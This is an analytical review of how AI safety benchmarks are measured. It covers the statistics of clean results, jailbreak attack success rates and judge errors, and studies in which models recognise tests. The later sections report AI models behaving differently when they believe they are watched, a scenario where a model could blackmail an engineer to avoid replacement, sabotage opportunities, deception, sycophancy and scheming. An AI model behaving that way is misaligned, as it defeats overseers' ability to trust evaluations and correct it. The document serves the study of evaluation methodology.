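The closeness of the two rates is not the main reason the result at 0.1% is weak. Even if the alternative were a perfectly safe model with a rate of zero, 520 clean prompts would give a ratio of 0.59.

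Kaur defines the evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a given testing budget. With a budget of 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can halve the odds that a model has an elevated rate of harm only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are informative about common harms but not about sufficiently rare ones, for which developers should look for other evidence instead of bigger benchmarks. The budget is an assumption, and an evaluator with more money could lower the threshold, but only in proportion to the number of prompts. Kaur does not say which catastrophic harms fall below the threshold, because nobody has good estimates of how often models would help with something like a biological weapon.

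The size of the shift needed depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts from even odds that a model is dangerous, and considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, should want those odds to fall a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. Showing that one model is safer than another is harder. An evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, and with 520 the chance is 22.6%.

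I would not lean on one of the paper's more striking claims, that a clean result can outweigh a single observed failure.

With 520 prompts, an evaluator expects about five failures if the failure rate is 1% and about three if it is 0.5%. A single failure therefore favours the lower rate, though less strongly than no failures would. If the rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 1.54. Whatever the rates, a failure that others can reproduce proves that the model can produce the harmful output, and no number of clean prompts can disprove that.

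Skilled attackers can extract more evidence from fewer trials. Now let *p*₁ and *p*₀ be the chances that a whole attack campaign succeeds against a dangerous model and an acceptable one. If they are 90% and 10%, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third, because the attack nearly always works on acceptable models too. These figures are illustrative. To measure the real ones, a laboratory would have to run the campaign against models it already knew to be dangerous or acceptable, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratories report doing so. A campaign counts as one trial even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on earlier answers.

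### Prompts that fail together

Benchmarks often consist of variations on a few dozen templates, so a model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others. Suppose a test has 520 prompts, made from 52 templates with ten versions each. If the model always treated the versions of a template alike, the test would amount to 52 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%.

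Most benchmarks lie somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. With ten versions and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts provide roughly as much information as 274 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1%. This correction is only approximate. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which describes the correlation directly and gives a bound of about 0.8%. Under either method, a clean result is more likely to occur by luck than the simple formula implies, and the likelihood ratio is closer to 1.

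This problem still arises in current evaluations such as *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark of risks drawn from regulations and company policies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both have perfect average scores on it for refusing to depict violence and to produce adult content. The evaluation used eight prompts for each of the narrower risks within such categories: an original and a variant, each in four languages. If a model refused all eight, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be 31% even if the results were independent, which is unlikely for translations of the same request.

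Evaluators also need to say what they counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses in four cases out of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that these cases were prompts, and that the developers had sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, or 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, the number of harmful responses could be anything from 4 to 20, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. The card therefore doesn't establish the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

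Adding more prompts to a test can't make up for drawing them from the wrong population. If all the harm comes from one kind of request that is almost absent from the test but makes up nearly all real traffic, the test will probably find no harm even though nearly every user gets a harmful answer. This extreme case proves that a clean test result puts no limit on harm in real use without some assumption linking the test to that use. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. However, the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

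### Carrying a score to another population

Reweighting a score by the new population's mix of cases provides such a link. If only 0.1% of traffic is hostile, the invented chatbot's rates of 1% on everyday prompts and 11% on hostile ones average to about 1.0%, half the announced 2%.

The calculation assumes that the rate within each group stays fixed when the population changes. The next table shows what happens if it doesn't, first when more persistent attackers raise the hostile rate to 40%, then when harder questions raise the everyday rate to 2%.

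| Hostile share of traffic | Rates as tested | Hostile rate rises to 40% | Everyday rate rises to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 20.5% | 6.5% |

When almost all of a company's customers are friendly, a large error in its estimated failure rate under attack can have little effect on its estimated average failure rate, although the few successful attacks may matter most. To get the average right, the company needs an accurate failure rate for ordinary use. The failure rate under attack matters far more to the average for a service that is constantly attacked.

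Rates within a group often change because the group is a mixture. Suppose 100 of the 900 everyday prompts were medical and produced 8 of the 9 harmful answers. The medical rate is then 8%, and the rate for the other 800 is about 0.1%. If a clinic adopts the chatbot and half of its everyday prompts are medical, the everyday rate rises to about 4%, even though the chatbot handles each kind of question as before. Splitting the group in two solves this, but finer groups contain fewer prompts, so by the rule of three each group can establish less.

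Reweighting can also magnify chance errors. The 11% comes from only 100 prompts. Those prompts had a weight of one tenth in the original test, and the margin of error on the 2% was a little under one percentage point. At 50% hostile traffic, their weight rises to one half, and the 6% could plausibly be between 3% and 9%.

### Weighting refusals by real traffic

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, Cheng Yu and colleagues apply this idea to published scores. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

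calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The example is Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), the predecessor of *AIR-BENCH Live*. The prevalences come from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of more than a million exchanges between real users and a free chatbot.

Two results in the paper's main table cannot be right, and they remain in the latest version. The table gives 11.5 unrefused requests about violence per 1,000 queries, but only 7.9 queries per 1,000 were about violence. The paper's appendix shows that the main table lists the refusal rate and result for violence under sexual content, and vice versa. The table below uses the appendix's refusal rates.

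| Category | Refusal rate | Requests per 1,000 queries | Unrefused per 1,000, as printed | Unrefused per 1,000, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Violence | 84.8% | 7.9 | 11.5 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59.3 | 1.2 | 11.5 |

With the refusal rates swapped, the formula gives about 1.5 for violence and 9 for sexual content, so the printed order is wrong with either set of rates. The correction strengthens Yu and colleagues' argument, because the two refusal rates differ by only about four percentage points, but unrefused sexual requests are nearly ten times as frequent as unrefused violent ones.

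That tenfold gap comes from WildChat's users, however. *WildChat* acknowledges that an anonymous service may attract people who want conversations they would avoid elsewhere. It reports sexual content in 5.93% of its own data but in 0.08% of ShareGPT, another set of chatbot conversations. With ShareGPT's prevalences, the sexual figure falls from 11.5 per 1,000 to about 0.16, and the violent one to 0.09. With prevalences from a third collection, Open Assistant, the violent figure is higher than the sexual one. Yu and colleagues concede that WildChat is a biased sample and want only to show that prevalence can change how people read a benchmark. The other collections support that point, but they also show that no single ranking of the categories holds for chatbots in general.

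The fixed-rate assumption is doubtful here too. *AIR-Bench 2024* has 5,694 prompts written to match risks in regulations and company policies, not drawn from what people type. A WildChat user who wants explicit fiction may paste in a long jailbreak or ask for something mild, and Haiku's refusal rate could differ from 80.6% in either case. The formula also counts every answer short of a full refusal as exposure to harm, including ambiguous answers that receive half marks on the benchmark.

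Risk depends on the size of a loss as well as its frequency, so Yu and colleagues extend the calculation to money, using copyright as an example. They multiply rough figures for successful attacks, the prevalence of jailbreaks, the chance of a lawsuit, a medium-sized platform's traffic and a typical court award of about $31,600 to get an illustrative loss of about $10,000 a year. However, an expected loss depends on the average award. Awards in their data run from hundreds of dollars to millions, and a few huge ones pull the average far above the typical award. If the awards follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the paper's cut-off points suggest, the average is about thirteen times the typical award, and the expected loss is well over $100,000 a year.

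For newer models with perfect scores, the formula gives a frequency of exactly zero, no matter how common the requests are. The rule of three gives a better figure. If a model refuses all 100 of 100 independent sexual requests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3%. In traffic like WildChat's, that would mean up to 1.8 unrefused requests per 1,000 queries.

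## Replications of attack success rate comparisons

Researchers routinely compare attack success rates to decide which model is safer or which jailbreaking method is stronger. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Microsoft researchers checked this practice by rerunning parts of well-known studies and rereading their prompts. They found comparisons between success rates that measured different things, and prompts labeled harmful that contained no forbidden request.

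### What a success rate estimates

The researchers use a medical trial to illustrate the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Doctors want to know how future patients will fare, so they use these percentages to estimate survival among all such patients. Statisticians call the quantity that a score should estimate the estimand. No doctor would accept a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however many patients took part.

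For jailbreaking, the researchers define the estimand with a probabilistic threat model that combines a criterion for what counts as a harmful answer, a distribution of attackers' goals, and conditions such as the attackers' access and resources. In a study, the judge represents the success criterion and the list of prompts represents the distribution of goals, which is Adcock and Collier's step from a definition to an instrument. The study also needs a rule for turning several attempts at one goal into a single verdict.

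Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, means that comparing their estimands makes sense for the claim in question. The second, measurement validity, means that each rate is a sound estimate of its own estimand. In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2024) went further and argued that researchers generally should not compare these rates across time, settings or systems. The later position is easier to defend, because a company that tests two versions of its chatbot with the same prompts, the same number of attempts and an equally accurate judge has good grounds for comparing the results.

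### One attempt against 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak had a success rate of 0.89 against Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 0.31 for an established method called GCG. For each goal, they collected 8 answers under each of 49 settings, most of which varied the randomness of the model's word choices. A scoring program then picked the most promising of these 392 answers for the judge. For GCG, they collected one answer per goal.

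The 0.89 is therefore roughly the share of goals for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded. As with the invented chatbot, more tries make at least one success more likely. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, all 392 fail with probability 0.99³⁹², or about 2%, so at least one succeeds about 98% of the time.

| Chance per attempt | At least one success in 50 | At least one success in 392 |
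|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Huang and colleagues' method may still be better, but these two numbers are not enough to show that. GCG produced 500 candidate prompts for each goal, so a fairer test would have taken the best result from 392 of them.

The Microsoft researchers also reran Huang and colleagues' experiment with the same 100 prompts, collecting 49 answers to each prompt under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single answer stayed near 0.2 under all but the most random settings, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. If the single-answer figure carries over to the original comparison, the newer method would have trailed GCG's 0.31 with one attempt each. On the smaller 7B model, the single-answer rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings do have some effect on it.

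A best-of-49 success rate can rise while the single-answer rate stays the same if the chance of success is spread across more prompts. For example, if 20 of 100 prompts always succeed and the other 80 never do, both rates are 20%. Suppose a more random setting lowers the chance of success to 80% for each of the first 20 prompts and raises it to 5% for each of the other 80. The single-answer rate is still 20%, but the best-of-49 rate is now about 94%.

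Other studies set a stricter standard for success. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that an attack's success rate can fall sharply when researchers require a prompt to succeed repeatedly, because prompts that worked once by luck no longer count. A prompt that works half the time would pass ten checks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

A developer can avoid ambiguity about attack success rates by publishing two figures, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does: the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. For cyber misuse, influence operations and general harmful content, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still produce a harmful answer in most scenarios. A reader who saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate the model's resistance to attack.

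### Repeating the unmodified request

The second replication concerns a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods on eight models by Junjie Chu and colleagues. They gave each method about 50 attempts per goal but sent each unmodified request, their baseline, only once. The Microsoft researchers sent the same 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with highly random sampling, and counted a request as successful if any of the 50 answers was. The success rate was 0.83. In the 2024 comparison, the best of the 17 methods scored 0.88 on this model and most of the others scored less than 0.6.

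The two studies used different judges, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable either. But the result is a good reason to use a stronger baseline, in which plain repetition gets as many attempts as the new method (50, for example).

If every request had the same chance of success, a 3.5% chance per attempt would be enough to reach 0.83 over 50 attempts. The replication is also vulnerable to the judge's mistakes, which accumulate in the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the probability of at least one false success in *K* attempts as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*K*, where *f* is the chance that the judge wrongly flags a harmless answer. A judge that wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless answers would produce 0.83 over 50 attempts even if the model never gave a harmful one. The 0.83 is therefore good evidence that a best-of-50 score is easy to raise, but weaker evidence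 that Llama 2 helped with 83% of the requests.

Human labels suggest that automated judges often flag harmless answers as harmful in attack tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four open models. People rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, a method that samples many answers had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest once the researchers discounted false flags.

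This sample makes judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test because it leaves out the plain refusals that the first judge correctly left unflagged. It also cannot show how many harmful answers that judge missed. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

### Prompts that ask for nothing forbidden

Even with equal attempts and a perfect judge, an attack success rate is not valid if the prompts do not test what the study intends to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories of use that AI companies prohibit. They reported that attacks in the political category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities.

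The Microsoft researchers compared the ten political prompts with the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. It forbade political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They concluded that complying with one of the prompts would clearly break the policy, while seven prompts were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Many of the prompts only ask whether the model can do something and name no candidate, policy or audience. When asked for help with campaign posts, for example, Llama 3 just asked for more information. It refused the one prompt that clearly tested the policy.

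This classification is the researchers' own interpretation. The policy also banned "facilitating" political campaigning, and someone who reads that word broadly would count more of the seven borderline prompts as violations, though two of the ten prompts would still not belong in the test.

Prompts of unequal difficulty also undermine rankings of harms. If a model complies more often with prompts about adult content than with prompts about crime, the adult prompts may have been milder. A comparison makes more sense if both sets come from requests that people send to a deployed system, because it then shows how often the model complies with each kind in real use.

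### Two equally safe systems, two scores

A judge's errors affect the rate in a way that anyone can calculate. Let *a* be the true success rate, the share of answers that are really harmful. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful. Correct marks make up TPR × *a* of all answers. Harmless answers make up 1 − *a* of the total, so false marks contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). Adding the two gives

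expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

*Comparison requires valid measurement* applies this formula to an example with two equally safe systems and a judge that is equally accurate on both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's true positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Judge's false positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
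| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

System B looks more dangerous only because the judge flags its answers more readily. Publishing the judge's overall accuracy, even separately for each system, would not reveal the problem.

Something similar seems to have happened with real models. The researchers cite results from Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer.

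Changing the judge's instructions can change how harmful a model appears and where it ranks. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests and had one judge model mark them under 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share moved by only about two percentage points. Models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places, but the safest and least safe models kept their positions.

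Most of this change came from copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful. The harmful share for copyright requests changed by 39.6 points, and no other category changed by more than 5.4. Zhang had no human labels, so we can't tell from the experiment which version of the instructions was right.

### Correcting the chatbot's 2%

If a company knows its judge's error rates, it can run the formula backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

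*a* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose the invented company's judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Correcting the announced 2% for these errors gives (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. About half of the 20 answers the judge marked harmful would be harmless. The next table gives the corrected rate for other judges that also report 2%.

| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | Judge catches 90% of harmful answers | Judge catches 50% of harmful answers |
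|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

A judge with a false positive rate of 2% would report a 2% attack success rate for a chatbot that never gave a harmful answer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false positives cause most of the error when violations are rare, because nearly every item is non-violating and could be wrongly flagged.

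The company also has to measure the judge's error rates, and a small sample leaves them quite uncertain. Suppose people label 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers, and the judge caught 180 of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues' method then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.9% for the chatbot's true rate. If the company labels 2,000 harmless answers instead and finds 20 false flags, the interval narrows to between 0.1% and 2.4%. Labelling more harmful answers would hardly help in this case. Lee and colleagues advise evaluators to run a small pilot first and then use the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most.

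### Error rates from other answers

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the test as it did on the labelled answers. A current benchmark shows how badly this can fail. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) states a clear threat model in which an attacker sends one text prompt, sees one reply, and cannot adapt or look inside the model. Maple, Yucel and colleagues sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, both directly and in versions rewritten with known jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe answers was 11.08% for the direct requests and 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

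Maple and colleagues also report that their judge missed 16.4% of violating answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those error rates cannot hold for the benchmark's own answers, because even a model that never broke a rule would score 37.9%, and real violations would push the score higher. Correcting the 18.65% score for these error rates gives a true violation rate of minus 42%, which is impossible.

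The labelled answers were probably harder to judge. They came from only 15 requests, all rewritten as jailbreaks, and some came from other models. One person labelled most of them. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they withhold each model's results for particular harms because they cannot yet give adequate margins of error. Three of the models scored as safer under attack than without it. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them, or the judge may have misread their replies. Readers could not have spotted the inconsistency without the published error rates.

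Using the same judge error rates for two models can rank them in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with biology questions that have known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. After a correction with shared error rates, it was 33 points behind, and the confidence interval ruled out a tie. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A correction that used separate human labels for each model restored the right order but put the gap at 14.9 points.

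These answers were right or wrong rather than safe or harmful, but the formula is the same. Fiedler recommends that evaluators measure the judge's error rates separately for each model. If the judge is inaccurate or its error rates differ between models, they should weaken the claim rather than choose the correction that gives the most favorable result.

### The reach of the replications

Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 0.83 is not evidence of how current models respond to repeated requests. The counting problem applies to models of any age, though, and the 2026 studies found serious judge errors with newer models. The Microsoft researchers also chose their examples to illustrate an argument, so the replications cannot show what share of published comparisons fail. In the papers they read, they often found that the definition of success was ambiguous and that the accompanying code did not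 include the calculation. Other researchers can rarely correct a comparison unless the original team logged its data in great detail.

A comparison can be coherent even if it defines safety poorly. The researchers imagine a study that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Two teams could apply that rule to the same prompts without error, and their attack success rates would be comparable but useless. A more realistic worry is that most jailbreaking studies equate safety with refusal, even when the refusal is needless.

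Kaur accepts these criticisms and adds that a success rate alone does not measure evidence. But Kaur rejects the conclusion, sometimes drawn from such critiques, that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The Microsoft researchers do not draw this conclusion either, because they object only to comparisons that fail their two requirements.

They also exempt red teaming that aims to find failures rather than measure how common they are. If a tester finds that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, engineers can start fixing the fault without knowing how many attempts it took. The number of attempts and the mix of goals matter once someone turns such findings into a percentage and compares it with another.

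## Experiments on models that recognise a test

Using equal numbers of attempts and an accurate judge can make two attack success rates comparable, but both rates are still measured in tests. They apply to a product only if the model behaves the same way with customers as with evaluators, which may not be true if the model can recognise a test (evaluation awareness).

Researchers use the term for three findings that need different evidence: that a model can tell a test from ordinary use, that it says it suspects a test, and that it acts differently as a result. Only a change in behaviour affects the score, and a model can recognise a test, and even say so, without changing its behaviour.

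A model's statements about being tested can by themselves undermine trust in a result. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

### Recognition that a model does not mention

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, before it produces words. The researchers trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in writing and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores well if the rebuilt activation is close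 to the original.

For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 random tokens (words or parts of words) from the model's responses and generated a description at each one. An automated grader then checked the descriptions for references to a test. If it flagged even one, the transcript was counted as showing awareness of a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

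Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its method detected Claude recognising a test on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark, and in 16% of runs on a test of destructive actions such as deleting important files. Claude never mentioned a test in the destructive-action runs. The method detected recognition in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

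Nobody can directly observe what a model recognises, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure of this changed as expected. It was higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they pushed the model's activations in a direction associated with testing, and fell when they pushed the other way. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences could be due to chance.

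These checks support comparisons between tests, but they don't justify taking the 26% literally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the one-in-50 rule arbitrary and say that the measure is not calibrated. If the grader raised a false alarm on 0.6% of descriptions, it would wrongly flag 26% of transcripts. The low rate in ordinary conversations makes a general error of that size less likely, but programming transcripts might set off more false alarms than those conversations do. The researchers flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from programming work inside Anthropic, and both were about designing evaluations. This is reassuring, but with a sample of 50, the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

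The measure can also miss cases where a model recognises a test. In one scenario, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The method flagged fewer of these transcripts than the number in which Claude openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage.

Rates also depend on whether researchers count turns or whole transcripts. *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites Anthropic's results for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Unspoken recognition appeared in about 8% of the model's turns but 29% of transcripts.

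### Recognition that a model does mention

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether models would sabotage safety research (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). Four models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they had chances to do deliberately poor work, for instance when preparing data to train their own replacements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the human users and the output of the software tools.

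The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage. An automated judge flagged some runs, but every flag that people reviewed was a mistake. The models did mention that they might be in a test, and some did so often.

| Model | Mentions a test, without reasoning | Mentions a test, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | 12.7% | 17.1% |

GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers could not read its private reasoning, so its zero is not comparable with the other figures. A mention also does not show that a model had concluded it was being tested, because models often raised the possibility and then carried on as if the work were real.

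The simulated user could rewind a conversation and try another approach, and often did so after the model voiced suspicion. Counting only the final version of each conversation would therefore miss many versions in which the model voiced suspicion. Souly and colleagues report separate rates for the final version, any version and the average over versions. These rates can differ for the same transcripts, so an evaluation record that gives only one without saying which could mislead readers.

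Souly and colleagues also asked the models directly to tell tests from real work. They took records of AISI staff using Claude for programming, summarised the tasks and reran them in the simulation. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated versions, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios were much easier to recognise, often because the stakes were so high.

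Better simulation can reduce suspicion caused by the environment, such as implausible tool output, but not suspicion caused by the task. Few people currently ask a model to retrain its successor, so a model has good reason to doubt such a request. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that awareness in open models depends on how plausible the task is, not on how realistic the scenario looks. Suspicion of the task need not invalidate the test. The model may be just as suspicious when given the same task in real use, in which case the result would still carry over.

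A model can get better at recognising tests while disclosing that awareness less often. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, while the share of interactions in which it disclosed any awareness fell from 11% to 2.3%. An evaluator who relied only on the model's statements would have wrongly concluded that it recognised tests less often.

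### Weakly related abilities in open models

Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models to find out whether evaluation awareness is a single ability. They first asked the models to separate test transcripts from real ones. The score was the probability that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study.

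Much of this recognition depended on format. Benchmarks tend to have multiple-choice layouts and stiff wording, which real users seldom use. When Nayan and colleagues varied the format and purpose of prompts independently, the best score fell to 0.622. But the models' internal states held more information than their answers. A simple classifier applied to those states still scored at least 0.98 after rewording that cut one model's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%.

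They then compared six measures across the models and found a significant correlation in only one of the 15 pairs. Models that were better at detecting tests were less affected by changes in how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). One would expect the opposite if the models that notice tests also adapt to them.

The 14 non-significant correlations are weaker evidence, because with about 35 models a correlation below roughly a third would not reach significance, and noisy measures of a single ability can correlate poorly. The study therefore gives good reason not to substitute one awareness score for another, but it does not prove that the abilities are separate.

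The distinction between internal signals and answers may explain why two studies differ on the effect of model size. Nayan and colleagues found that detection improved only slightly with size, by about 0.07 for every tenfold increase. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* found a clear increase across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, but it measured internal signals rather than answers.

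### Changes in behaviour

OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that a model's awareness of a test can change how often it misbehaves, as OpenAI recounts in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). Anthropic has looked for the same effect by suppressing the internal signals associated with testing and repeating its behavioural tests. The table gives approximate rates of misbehaviour from its system cards, as collected in *Should unreasonable beliefs count as alignment failures?*

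| Model | Misbehaviour in the ordinary test | With test signals suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8% | 17.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Opus 4.6 misbehaved a third less often than Opus 4.5 in the ordinary test, but their rates were almost equal when the signals were suppressed. A buyer comparing the ordinary scores would see an improvement that may depend largely on the test setting. For these two models, the last column gives the result of the intervention with the largest effect, so it is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

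For the models before Opus 4.7, the increase in misbehaviour was mostly in going along with harmful instructions. For Opus 4.7, it was largest for unprompted deception, although the rate stayed below 2%. Changing a model's activations may also affect more than its recognition of a test, so the suppressed condition may not match ordinary use.

Behaviour can also depend on a prompt's form when recognising a test plays no known part. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a separate AISI study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten statements with the same content, such as a claim that al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. Three models answered all 440 prompts, and two judge models scored the answers from 0 to 15.

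UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell* summarises an experiment in which questions drew almost no sycophancy. Statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the 15-point scale. A benchmark made up only of questions would miss nearly all the sycophancy that the same models show when users state opinions. The experiment did not examine whether the models recognised a test, and the summary cautions that it used single exchanges and synthetic prompts.

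### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity that covers all these cases. Take a behaviour, such as giving harmful answers, and measure how often it occurs on the same tasks in two settings. Call the rate in test-like settings P_T and the rate in settings that resemble ordinary use P_D. The Evaluation Differential is

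ED = P_T − P_D

A negative value means that the behaviour is more common in use than under test. The definition does not require the model to recognise a test, so it applies to the sycophancy result as well as to evaluation awareness. Each behaviour has its own differential, so a model may have a large one for deception and none for arithmetic.

A score averaged across test-like and ordinary settings cannot reveal the differential. One hypothetical model might show the behaviour every time in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while another shows it half the time in both. An evaluator who mixes the settings equally will measure 50% for each model, even though the differential is 100 percentage points for the first and zero for the second. A typical benchmark is worse because it includes no ordinary settings, so it provides no information about P_D.

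Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate the danger with hypothetical figures. A developer finds a model scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers do not share) in 5% of test runs and claims that the rate in use is below 10%. Suppose other evidence puts the differential, the test rate minus the rate in use, at −20 percentage points. The rate in use is then 5% − (−20%) = 25%, so the claim is false even though the test rate was well below 10%.

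The calculation assumes that the judge applies the same standard in both settings. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers in benchmark format and 3% in chat format, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to have a differential of −2 points.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose dividing the differential by the typical spread of the scores to compare different behaviours. This can make rare harms look trivial. If a yes-or-no outcome occurs 5% of the time under test and 25% in use, the result is about −0.6, which statisticians would usually call a medium effect. If a harm occurs 0.01% of the time under test and 0.1% in use, the result is only about −0.04, although the harm is ten times as common in use. The researchers treat the plain difference as the main figure and advise auditors to report both.

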